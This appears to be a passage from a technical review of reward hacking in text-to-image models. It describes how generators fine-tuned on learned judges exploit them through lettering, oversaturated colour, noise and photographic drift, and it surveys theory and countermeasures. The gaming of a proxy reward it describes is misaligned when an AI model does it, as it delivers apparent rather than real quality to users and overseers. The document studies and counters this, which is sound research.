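Hong and colleagues built another judge to oppose these errors. ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL, an existing vision-language model, without changing its weights. The program asks the model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the image scores 0.75.

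The researchers trained only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. In each round, a program collected images that were misjudged with the current wording, had a language model work out why and propose new wordings, and kept the wordings that worked best. The initial question asked only about unrealistic artefacts. The final version mentioned lighting, object placement and blending errors, and included an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

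ArtifactReward gave the sound image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs (80%). Hong and colleagues don't say that these pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question, so its accuracy on new pairs may be lower.

They then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward as an additional reward. GPT-4o rated the results for realism and aesthetics on a benchmark called WISE. Hong and colleagues ran the comparison on two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights:

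| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
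| HPS + detector | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Fine-tuning on HPS alone made the small model's pictures more realistic but the large model's less realistic. Training on Fréchet distance had similarly helped poor generators and could harm good ones.

ArtifactReward improved realism in every run. When the reward included HPS, ArtifactReward also lowered the aesthetic rating, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o had evidently rated the oversaturated pictures as more attractive, so it shares this bias with HPS, the judge it was supposed to check. People might like those pictures too, but the researchers did not ask them. The only human judgments in the study were the labels for the pairs and the researchers' own inspection of the pictures.

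The realism ratings have a similar problem. ArtifactReward and GPT-4o are both multimodal language models, so they may overlook the same flaws. On a second benchmark, which uses two other language models as judges, ArtifactReward usually improved the scores, but by much less.

### Arena's recipe

The website Arena shows visitors two images that anonymous generators made from the same prompt and asks which is better. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026), by a team from Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles, describes how to train on these votes. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry preference model to about five million votes on images from more than 100 generators. The model is built on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger network than the CLIP models behind PickScore and HPSv2. During training, the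 team slightly changed the images' colours and added faint noise so that the model would rely less on such details.

Even this preference model was a poor reward by itself. When Ban and colleagues used it alone to train FLUX.2-dev, a strong open generator, the reward kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the held-out judge, preferred the best checkpoint to the original model in only 50.7% of comparisons. The generated pictures were increasingly missing things specified in the prompt. With a single score, a more attractive picture can make up for a missing object.

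They therefore added a faithfulness reward, based on a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, such as whether a requested object is present. Used alone, this reward did even worse, with a win rate of 36.6%, because the pictures lost detail and style. Combining the two rewards raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the generator now added unrequested objects that made the required ones easier to recognise. For a prompt about toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A third reward, which discouraged unrequested additions and applied only to prompts that called for strictness, raised the win rate to 64.2%.

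The researchers then examined 205 of this model's failures and found two recurring exploits. One was unrequested garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin. The other was a drift towards photographs. When asked for a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original model followed the style, while the trained model made something close to a photograph. The LAION predictor had had the opposite effect on Stable Diffusion, so the direction of style inflation depends on the judge.

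For each exploit, they wrote a detector that asks a vision-language model a fixed question. The text detector looks at one image. The photograph detector compares the image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt, since it's difficult to say how realistic is too realistic without a reference. When either detector finds an exploit, it cancels any positive preference reward:

z_new = z − v × max( z, 0 )

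Here z is the normalised preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. If a detector flags an image with z = 1.5, its reward drops to 0, while a flagged image with z = −0.8 stays at −0.8. An image gets no bonus for avoiding the exploits, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors. When the researchers instead gave a bonus for passing the detectors, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

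The version with detectors had an overall win rate of 63.5%, no better than the 64.2% of the version without them. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%. Averaging the weights of the two models raised the win rate to 66.0%, which is within the margin of error of both.

More votes also helped. Ban and colleagues repeated the training without detectors, using preference models that had learned from fewer votes:

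| Votes used to train the preference model | Win rate over the original generator |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

These runs all included the checklist rewards, so they don't show whether more votes would have prevented the preference model's failure when used on its own. But that failure occurred with the full set of votes, which suggests that the amount of data was not the main problem.

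Unlike the other teams, Ban and colleagues had people compare their final models in blind votes on Arena. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 without detectors and to 1,202 after the team averaged the weights. The total gain of 69 points means people should prefer the new model to the original about 60% of the time. The last 12 points are less than the stated uncertainty of 13, so the votes don't establish that the detectors helped. Ideogram 4, a stronger generator, gained about 20 points without detectors.

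These votes are the best evidence that a learned preference score can improve a good generator when other rewards limit it. But Arena's visitors also supplied the votes used to train the preference model, so the result may not hold for people with other tastes. The checklists, the detectors and the preference model all use the same Qwen network, so they could miss the same flaws.

Arena's visitors did not vote on the models trained on preference alone, so the evidence that those models got worse comes from AI judges. With Gemini as the judge, the model trained on Arena's votes had a win rate of 50.7% and the one trained on PickScore had 46.1%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates were 41.7% and 51.7%, respectively. Both sets of results show little or no improvement from training on preference alone, but they differ on which reward did more harm.

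## Theoretical accounts of why learned judges can be exploited

Fine-tuning exploited even a preference model trained on about five million votes, so these failures don't come only from small or carelessly built judges. Researchers have offered four main explanations: judges discard information about images, they rely on patterns that people can't see, maximising any score reduces variety, and an approximate score almost always ranks some pair of generators in the wrong order. These explanations are compatible but apply to different exploits.

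### Information loss

A judge that scores images from their features gives the same score to any two images with the same features. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values of 8 bits each, so there are 2^1,572,864 possible images. Storing each of Inception's 2,048 features in 32 bits allows at most 2^65,536 different feature lists, so on average at least 2^1,507,328 images share each list. Most possible images look like static, so it isn't surprising that Alfarra and colleagues found static with almost the same features as a chosen photograph.

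FID then reduces the features of a whole set of images to a mean and a covariance, which discards more information. A generator that produces only two values can therefore be at distance zero from a Gaussian, as in the earlier example with 3 and 7. If the real values follow a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, a generator that produces −1 and +1 equally often matches both statistics. About 38% of the real values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but none of the generated ones do.

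For d features, d + 1 lists of feature values are enough to match the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. With two features, for example, three lists can do this if they lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, centred on zero and scaled correctly. Inception has 2,048 features, so a generator that could make only 2,049 different images could reach an FID of exactly zero if images with the required features exist. They may not, since Inception's features can't be negative, for instance, but the FID formula itself allows a score of zero with so few images.

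Discarding information is a problem only when the features leave out something people care about. A judge of dog pictures, for example, should ignore which way the dog faces. Information loss can't explain why a score rises, because a change that doesn't affect the features doesn't affect the score. The gradient doesn't push the generator towards such a change, but it doesn't correct the change either if something else causes it. Information loss is therefore most useful for explaining defects that go unpenalised, and it also explains how noise can get the same score as a photograph.

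A judge whose features do record the defect would be evidence against this account. HPS, for example, scored malformed objects higher than sound ones almost half the time. If a small classifier trained on HPS's features could reliably tell the two apart, then the features contained the information and the final scoring step failed to use it.

A network can also mix up the information it keeps. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and activating one concept partly activates others. Suppose a judge measures realism along the direction (1, 0), and a certain texture activates the direction (0.6, 0.8). The texture adds 0.3 to the realism score at its usual strength of 0.5 and adds 6 at a strength of 10, although the image has not become more realistic.

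Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used such overlaps to calculate which change to an input should fool a small network most. Actual attacks came close to the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes squeezed into two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random changes scored 0. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not the only cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest it may be the main cause. However, they changed superposition directly only in toy models. In a real image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition.

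### Patterns that people can't see

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on the near-linearity of networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked to the training data instead. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label y, which is +1 or −1:

average of y · f(x) > 0

The feature is robust if the correlation survives when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

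average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if the attack makes this second average negative.

Suppose one corner of the picture has a brightness of 0.501 in every dog photograph (y = +1) and 0.499 in every cat photograph (y = −1). The feature f = 1,000 × (brightness − 0.5) is then +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, so it predicts the label perfectly. Darkening that corner of a dog photograph by 0.007 changes f from +1 to −6, and nobody can see the difference. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier will use this feature as readily as ears or a tail.

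To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images that looked mislabelled:

1. They chose a wrong class for each training photograph.
2. They made a small change to the photograph that led a standard classifier to choose that class.
3. They gave the changed photograph the wrong class as its label, so a person might see a dog labelled "frog".
4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

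The table shows how often the new classifiers were right. Restricted ImageNet is an easier version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, same wrong class for all images of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every changed dog is labeled "frog", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy means that the invisible changes added patterns that also occur in photos of real frogs.

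This would also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the changed images and found that attacks on the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. Similarly, an attack on one judge would often fool a held-out judge trained on the same data.

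In one of several replies, Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* showed that when the wrong class is random, the changes can introduce a little robust evidence for that class. The version with a fixed wrong class controls for this, because its robust evidence would lead a classifier to the wrong answer.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for image changes that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right label. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary attacks fooled it 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the experiment with a fixed wrong class, and the new classifier labelled 2.5% of real photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when he used ordinary attacks. Changes of this kind exploit an accident of one network's weights and carry no useful pattern. Engstrom,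 Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features, and that fixing the accidents would not remove the examples that do come from such features.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found both kinds among ordinary attacks. They took attacks that had succeeded against a CIFAR-10 classifier and tried them on four copies trained from different random starting weights. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the attacks shifted the copies' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. When the limit was 8/255, only 0.2% did.

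Attacks that relied on accidents were also easier to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes they had used in training, about 86% of images from attacks designed not to transfer went back to their original label, while 95% of ordinary attacks still worked. This may be why random alterations helped so much in CLIP-guided image making but didn't stop lettering from appearing, since lettering is a real pattern in CLIP's training data.

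Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that non-robust features carry much general information about images. They made training sets that contained only such features, trained networks on them by several methods, and expressed the accuracy as a share of what each method achieves with ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the share was 0.65 for training with labels but 0.14 for a diffusion model, which reached 0.86 with robust features. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning, which is related to the method used to train CLIP, reached 0.43 with non-robust features and 0.79 with robust ones. These results suggest that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for classifiers than generally useful features. If so, a held-out judge trained by a different method from the first judge should share fewer of its exploits.

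Non-robust features explain invisible attacks and some noise exploits, but they don't directly explain lettering or oversaturated colour, which anyone can see. The broader point that training makes a judge use whatever predicts the label does explain cue substitution, because the word "pizza" does predict pizza. One could test this account by training a new judge on exploit images labelled with the old judge's scores. If the new judge learned nothing that helped with ordinary images, as happened with Nakkiran's attacks, the exploit relied on an accidental flaw in the old judge rather than a predictive feature.

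### Maximisation and the loss of variety

None of this explains why a generator trained on an aesthetic score ends up making nearly the same picture every time. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that this would happen with any reward, even a perfect one. For a prompt c, training looks for the distribution p that solves

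maximise over p: average over images x drawn from p of r(x, c)

An average is lower than its largest value unless all the values are equal, so the distribution with the highest average reward produces only images with the highest possible score. Suppose a generator can make three images, with rewards of 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9. Making them equally often gives an average of 5.0, while making only the second gives 5.1. Maximizing the average therefore eliminates the other two images, even if the judge is exactly right that people like the second only slightly more.

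The proof assumes that training can reach any distribution. Real generators are more limited, but Jena and colleagues still saw a severe loss of variety when they trained only a small set of added weights. They also assume that few images tie for the highest score, because a generator could keep any mixture of tied images. An object detector that gives most pictures the same score may violate this assumption. The proof does not cover FID, which scores whole sets of images and penalises sets that vary too little.

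The same argument explains why dropout in the aesthetic predictor didn't preserve variety. Averaging a reward over random dropout gives another fixed reward, and maximising it also concentrates the output.

Clark and colleagues wrote that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards", referring to a run that collapsed to near-identical images. Jena and colleagues reject this and blame the maximisation of expected reward. Their explanation of the loss of variety is better, because maximising a reward without deficiencies would cause it too. But their proof doesn't explain why the remaining image might be bad, which can happen only if the judge wrongly scores a bad image highest. With a perfect judge, maximisation would produce one excellent image per prompt. Adding a rule that enforces variety would not correct a faulty judge, so the generator could still produce many different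 bad images.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports a result consistent with a faulty judge. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while two preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. CLIP had correctly predicted people's choices 60% of the time, compared with 73% to 88% for the other three judges in the study.

If variety fell just as fast under a reward that gave every image the same score, maximising the reward could not be the cause, and the training procedure would be the likely one.

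### Goodhart's law and a theorem about rewards

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

Style inflation is an example. Suppose people's liking for a picture with colour saturation s, between 0 and 1, is 10s − 8s². It rises from 0 at s = 0 to 3 at s = 0.5, peaks at s = 0.625 and falls to 2 at s = 1. In a training set with no saturation above 0.5, more saturation always means more liking. A judge that continues this trend in a straight line gives s = 1 a score of 6, so a generator trained on its scores will make colours as saturated as it can. This explanation would be less plausible if a judge trained on many oversaturated pictures with low ratings still rewarded saturation just as much.

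Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the general idea precise. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. For an image generator, the prompt is the situation, the image is the action, and the policy is the distribution from which the generator draws images. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of policy π and J₂(π) its average score from the judge. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

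J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can turn a real difference into a tie but can't reverse it. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

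The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" applies to sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

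A judge can rank every image correctly and still rank two generators in the wrong order. Suppose three images have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and a judge scores them 0, 2 and 3. A generator that always makes the middle image has an average true value of 1 and an average score of 2. A generator that makes the worst and the best image half the time each averages 1.5 on both. The judge therefore scores the first generator higher, although the second is better. To prevent such errors for a single prompt, the judge's scores must be a positive multiple of the true values plus a constant, and no learned judge is likely to achieve this.

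The proof relies on average reward being a linear function of how often a policy takes each action. If two such functions rise in even slightly different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem from a more general result about gradients, which also covers software that plans with a faulty model of its environment.

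Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies, an approximate reward can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true one. In the example with three images, the judge is safe if the generator must make the same image every time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on one line.

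The theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A digital image generator with a finite set of prompts meets these conditions if the judge scores each image separately.

A more serious objection, which Skalse and colleagues raise themselves, is that the definition is "arguably too strict". A judge counts as hackable even if it gets only a trivial difference wrong, or if it underrates a good policy that training would never find. They also stress that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. The theorem implies that every learned judge very likely has some exploit, but it doesn't predict which exploit a generator will find or how much harm that exploit will do.

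*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. The judge's score must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition for such a reward to be hackable as

J(π*) < J(π_ref)

where J is the average true reward, π* is the policy with the highest average score from the judge and π_ref is the starting policy. By this standard, the training run that lowered FID to 0.81 provides no evidence of hacking, because its images improved, even if they improved much less than the score.

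Experiments can show whether the theorem matters in practice. If people's ratings kept rising with the score through very long training runs, the theorem would still be true but largely irrelevant.

### What a KL penalty does to an exploit

A KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned generator's distribution p close to the original one, p₀. The aim is then to

maximise over p: average of r(x) − β · KL( p ‖ p₀ )

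where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the solution, define

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log( p*(x)/p₀(x) ) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL( p ‖ p* )

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is best when KL( p ‖ p* ) is zero, which happens only if p = p*. The best distribution is therefore p*, which is proportional to p₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ).

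Suppose 1% of the original generator's images contain an exploit that scores 3 points higher than everything else. At β = 1, the exploit's weight is 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.20 and the weight of the other images is 0.99, so the exploit makes up 0.20/1.19 ≈ 17% of the output. At β = 0.3, its weight rises to 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220 and its share to over 99%. Its share reaches half at β ≈ 0.65, so a moderate decrease in β can turn the exploit from a small part of the output into most of it.

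As β approaches zero, the solution approaches the complete concentration that Jena and colleagues describe. With any positive β, images with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so the penalty preserves some variety. But it has the same effect on improvements and exploits. A real improvement with the same starting probability and 3-point advantage would also get 17% of the output at β = 1. How real quality changes as a generator moves away from p₀ has to be measured, and researchers have done this mostly with language models.

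Jena and colleagues note that the KL term has no simple formula for diffusion models, so training penalises an upper bound on it, summed over the denoising steps. The trained model's distribution may therefore differ from p*.

Under the formula, how common an exploit becomes also depends on its starting probability. If that probability is one in a million instead of 1%, the exploit's share at β = 0.3 is about 2%. A generator trained on photographs often makes fairly saturated pictures but almost never makes pure noise, so a KL penalty should suppress noise exploits far more effectively than it suppresses style inflation. If noise became dominant despite a strong penalty and only a modest advantage in score, training would not be following the formula.

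## Trials of countermeasures

A trial of a countermeasure is easiest to interpret when researchers keep the generator, reward and training procedure the same and change only the countermeasure. Few trials do this, and most use other learned judges to decide whether the images improved. If those judges share the errors of the one used in training, a countermeasure can seem to work when the generator has only switched to an exploit that none of them detect.

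### Judges trained on adversarial examples

Alfarra and colleagues made FID harder to attack by retraining its network on adversarial examples. Such training also changes the network's gradient, so that following it adds recognisable features to an image, such as ears or fur, instead of mostly static.

Suppose a network can tell dogs from cats by a faint pattern or by the shape of the ears. Turning the dog pattern into the cat pattern takes a change of size 0.1, while turning a dog's ears into a cat's takes a change of size 10. During training, an attacker may change each image by up to 1. This is enough to reverse the pattern but not the ears, so a network that relies on the pattern makes many mistakes. After training, the output depends mainly on the ears, so following the gradient for "cat" changes the ears.

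*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) applied this training to CLIP. For each captioned image, Ganz and Elad found the change of size at most 1.5 that most reduced the image's similarity to its caption, then adjusted the image network's weights to restore the similarity. A change of size 1.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, is about one brightness step per value. They kept the changes this small because they wanted better gradients and feared that larger changes would destroy much of what CLIP had learned.

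They tested the new model, CLIPAG, in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts pen strokes until CLIP gives the drawing a high score for a prompt. ChatGPT wrote 100 prompts. Two other CLIP models then picked the prompt that best matched each drawing, a test in which random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Judge guiding the drawing | Random alterations | Aesthetic score | Correct, first CLIP model | Correct, second CLIP model |
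|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 3.70 | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 3.98 | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 4.14 | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 4.31 | 52% | 72% |

When the drawings were made with ordinary CLIP and no random alterations, the other CLIP models recognized almost nothing in them, so the exploits were specific to one network. Adversarial training helped, but using random alterations like those in AugCLIP with ordinary CLIP helped more and required no retraining. When Ganz and Elad used both, the benefit of CLIPAG was large when measured with one model and tiny when measured with the other. No people rated the drawings, and the aesthetic score also came from a model built on CLIP.

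CLIPAG could guide the pixels directly, without strokes or a generator, if the program used random alterations and started from a suitable low-resolution image. On COCO captions, the pictures had a higher average CLIP score than those of CogView, a generator with four billion weights (34.7 compared with 33.2), but a much worse FID (42.3 compared with 27.1). Ganz and Elad suspect that CLIPAG's colourful, artistic style caused the worse FID. Adversarial training can't be expected to prevent style inflation or written words, because strong colour and writing are much larger changes than the attacks used in training.

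Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared robust CLIP models with the judgments of people who saw a reference image and chose which of two others was more like it. On one test set, NIGHTS, which contains synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, colour and number of objects, an ordinary CLIP model agreed with people 87.2% of the time, and its adversarially trained version 92.3%. When an attacker could change each pixel value of the reference by up to 4/255, agreement fell to 0% for the ordinary model and 81.9% for the robust one.

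The results were weaker on the distorted patches that Zhang, Isola and colleagues had collected to test perceptual distances. Adversarial training raised the model's agreement with people from 68.2% to 74.1%, but an attacker could still reverse most of the robust model's correct choices, lowering agreement to 26.8%, which is worse than random guessing.

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, and these models got worse at classification but better at judging similarity. Croce and colleagues think the improvement came from the training suppressing features that mean nothing to people.

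Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and adjusted it until its CLIP features matched those of a chosen picture. With ordinary CLIP this produced noise, much like the images Alfarra and colleagues had used to get a low FID. With an adversarially trained version it produced a recognisable version of the picture. This is good evidence that adversarial training makes it harder to exploit a model with noise, but Croce and colleagues didn't train a generator against the model.

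### Staying near the original generator

A KL penalty leaves the judge unchanged but limits how far training can move the generator. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that there was still little statistical evidence that KL penalties or early stopping reduce overoptimisation.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, built the penalty into a new training method. Under the KL formula, the best generator p satisfies the following equation for any two images a and b made for the same prompt:

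log( p(a)/p₀(a) ) − log( p(b)/p₀(b) ) = ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

The term with Z is the same for both images, so it cancels. PRDP generates pairs of images and trains the generator to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, using the probabilities of all the denoising steps. If image a scores 2 points more than image b and β is 2, the right side is 1. Training should then multiply the original ratio of a's probability to b's by about 2.7.

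Deng and colleagues compared PRDP with DDPO, which has no KL penalty, by using each to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise its LAION aesthetic score. The prompts were 45 animal names, and each method used 128,000 scored images. With DDPO, the pictures stopped matching the prompts, and those for "cat", "butterfly" and "frog" looked similar. PRDP's pictures still showed the right animals and looked more attractive than before training.

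The evidence consists of sample images, without ratings from viewers. PRDP also differs from DDPO in its training objective, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. In a run on more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO lowered the HPSv2 score it was trained to raise, from 0.269 to 0.246, while PRDP reached 0.318. Unstable training caused DDPO's bad images in that run, and a more stable method can fix that without making the judge any harder to exploit.

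He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured what a KL penalty costs and tried to reduce that cost. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of the requested objects. GARDO applies the penalty only to images that do much better on the trained reward than on two other judges, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. For each image x, it computes

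U(x) = w(x) − average of w₁(x) and w₂(x)

where w is the share of the batch that the image beats on the trained reward, and w₁ and w₂ are its shares on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on GenEval but only 30% and 20% on the others has U = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. At first, the 10% of images with the highest U get the penalty, and the program adjusts this share during training. Unlike ArtifactReward, the extra judges don't contribute to the reward.

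GARDO also regularly replaces the original generator with the current one as the reference for the penalty, and it gives above-average images more weight if they differ from other images for the same prompt. The table shows results after 2,000 steps. HPSv3 is a newer version of HPSv2.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
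| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two middle rows, which differ only in the ordinary penalty. The penalty prevented the drops in HPSv3, PickScore and variety, but it also removed about two fifths of the gain on GenEval. GARDO kept the whole gain and avoided most of those drops. Its HPSv3 and PickScore results were still slightly below those of the untrained generator, so it didn't fully prevent exploitation.

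Some of the lost reward may only be delayed. With a different training algorithm, a generator with a penalty on every image reached 0.72 on GenEval after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, while its HPSv3 score fell from 11.51 to 10.04. The penalty had slowed both the rise in GenEval and the fall in HPSv3.

The penalty also limits exploration, because outputs that were rare at the start tend to stay rare even if they are good. He and colleagues tested this by training on prompts for one to nine objects and then asking for ten. Before training, the generator drew ten objects correctly 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% without a penalty, 27% with a weak penalty, 9% with a strong one, and 38% with GARDO.

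GARDO can't detect an exploit that scores highly with all three judges, as strong colour might. If an exploit survives until the program replaces the reference, the penalty starts to preserve it. He et al. relied on learned judges and sample images throughout their evaluation. Two of the other scores they report, from the LAION predictor and ImageReward, come from the same judges that determine where the penalty applies, so the table omits them.

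### Smoothing the judge or measuring its confidence

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, suspected that generators exploit places where a tiny change to the image changes the score a lot. They replaced the score r(x) with the lowest score among nearby images:

r_flat(x) = min over ‖ε‖ < ρ of r( x + ε )

Suppose image A scores 10, but a tiny change can lower its score to 4. Image B scores 8, and no such change lowers it below 7. The ordinary judge gives A the higher score, while the flattened judge gives B the higher score. AugCLIP averages over random alterations for a similar reason, but this method searches for the most damaging alteration. The program estimates that alteration with a single gradient step, and estimates the most damaging change to the generator's weights in the same way.

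In a run that trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, the sharpness r(x) − r_flat(x) correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are weak evidence that sharpness causes exploitation, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will be correlated. The training results are more informative. In the table, AlignProp and ReFL are existing methods that follow the judge's gradient.

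| Generator | Training on HPSv2 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 23.57 | 20.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 30.48 | 22.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ReFL, flattened | 31.43 | 22.41 |

For the older generator, ordinary training raised the HPS score but lowered PickScore, while training on the flattened judge raised both. Flattening also increased the HPS gain, so it probably made training more effective in general as well as reducing exploitation. For Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore ended almost exactly where it started, so there is little sign that the higher HPS score meant better pictures.

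Kim and Sim asked 17 people to compare images from four pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained with flattening and the other without. The flattened versions won between 57% and 65% of the votes on appearance, and between 57% and 68% on match to the prompt. Kim and Sim say the study was too small to be conclusive. It also didn't test whether flattening prevents particular exploits. Lettering and oversaturated colour would probably survive, because no tiny change to the image removes them.

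Another approach is to reward only scores in which the judge is confident. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) introduces TIA2, a benchmark of human judgements of how well images match their prompts. Several leading reward models often disagreed with these judgements, and fine-tuning with a reward model that agreed poorly with them led to noticeable overoptimisation.

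The proposed remedy, TextNorm, also scores each image against prompts with a deliberately different meaning. In simplified form, the new reward for image x and prompt c is

exp( r(x, c)/τ ) ÷ sum over c and the contrasting prompts c′ of exp( r(x, c′)/τ )

where τ controls how much the differences count. Suppose τ is 1 and the prompt is "four wolves". One image scores 2.0 for this prompt, 1.9 for "three wolves" and 1.8 for "five wolves", which gives a reward of 0.37. Another scores only 1.5 for "four wolves" but 0 for the other two, and gets 0.69. The second image wins because the judge clearly connects it with the right number.

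If strong colour raises an image's score equally for every prompt, the increase cancels out, so this method should remove much of the reward for style inflation. It would probably not stop a generator from writing "four" in the picture, since that raises the score mainly for the correct prompt.

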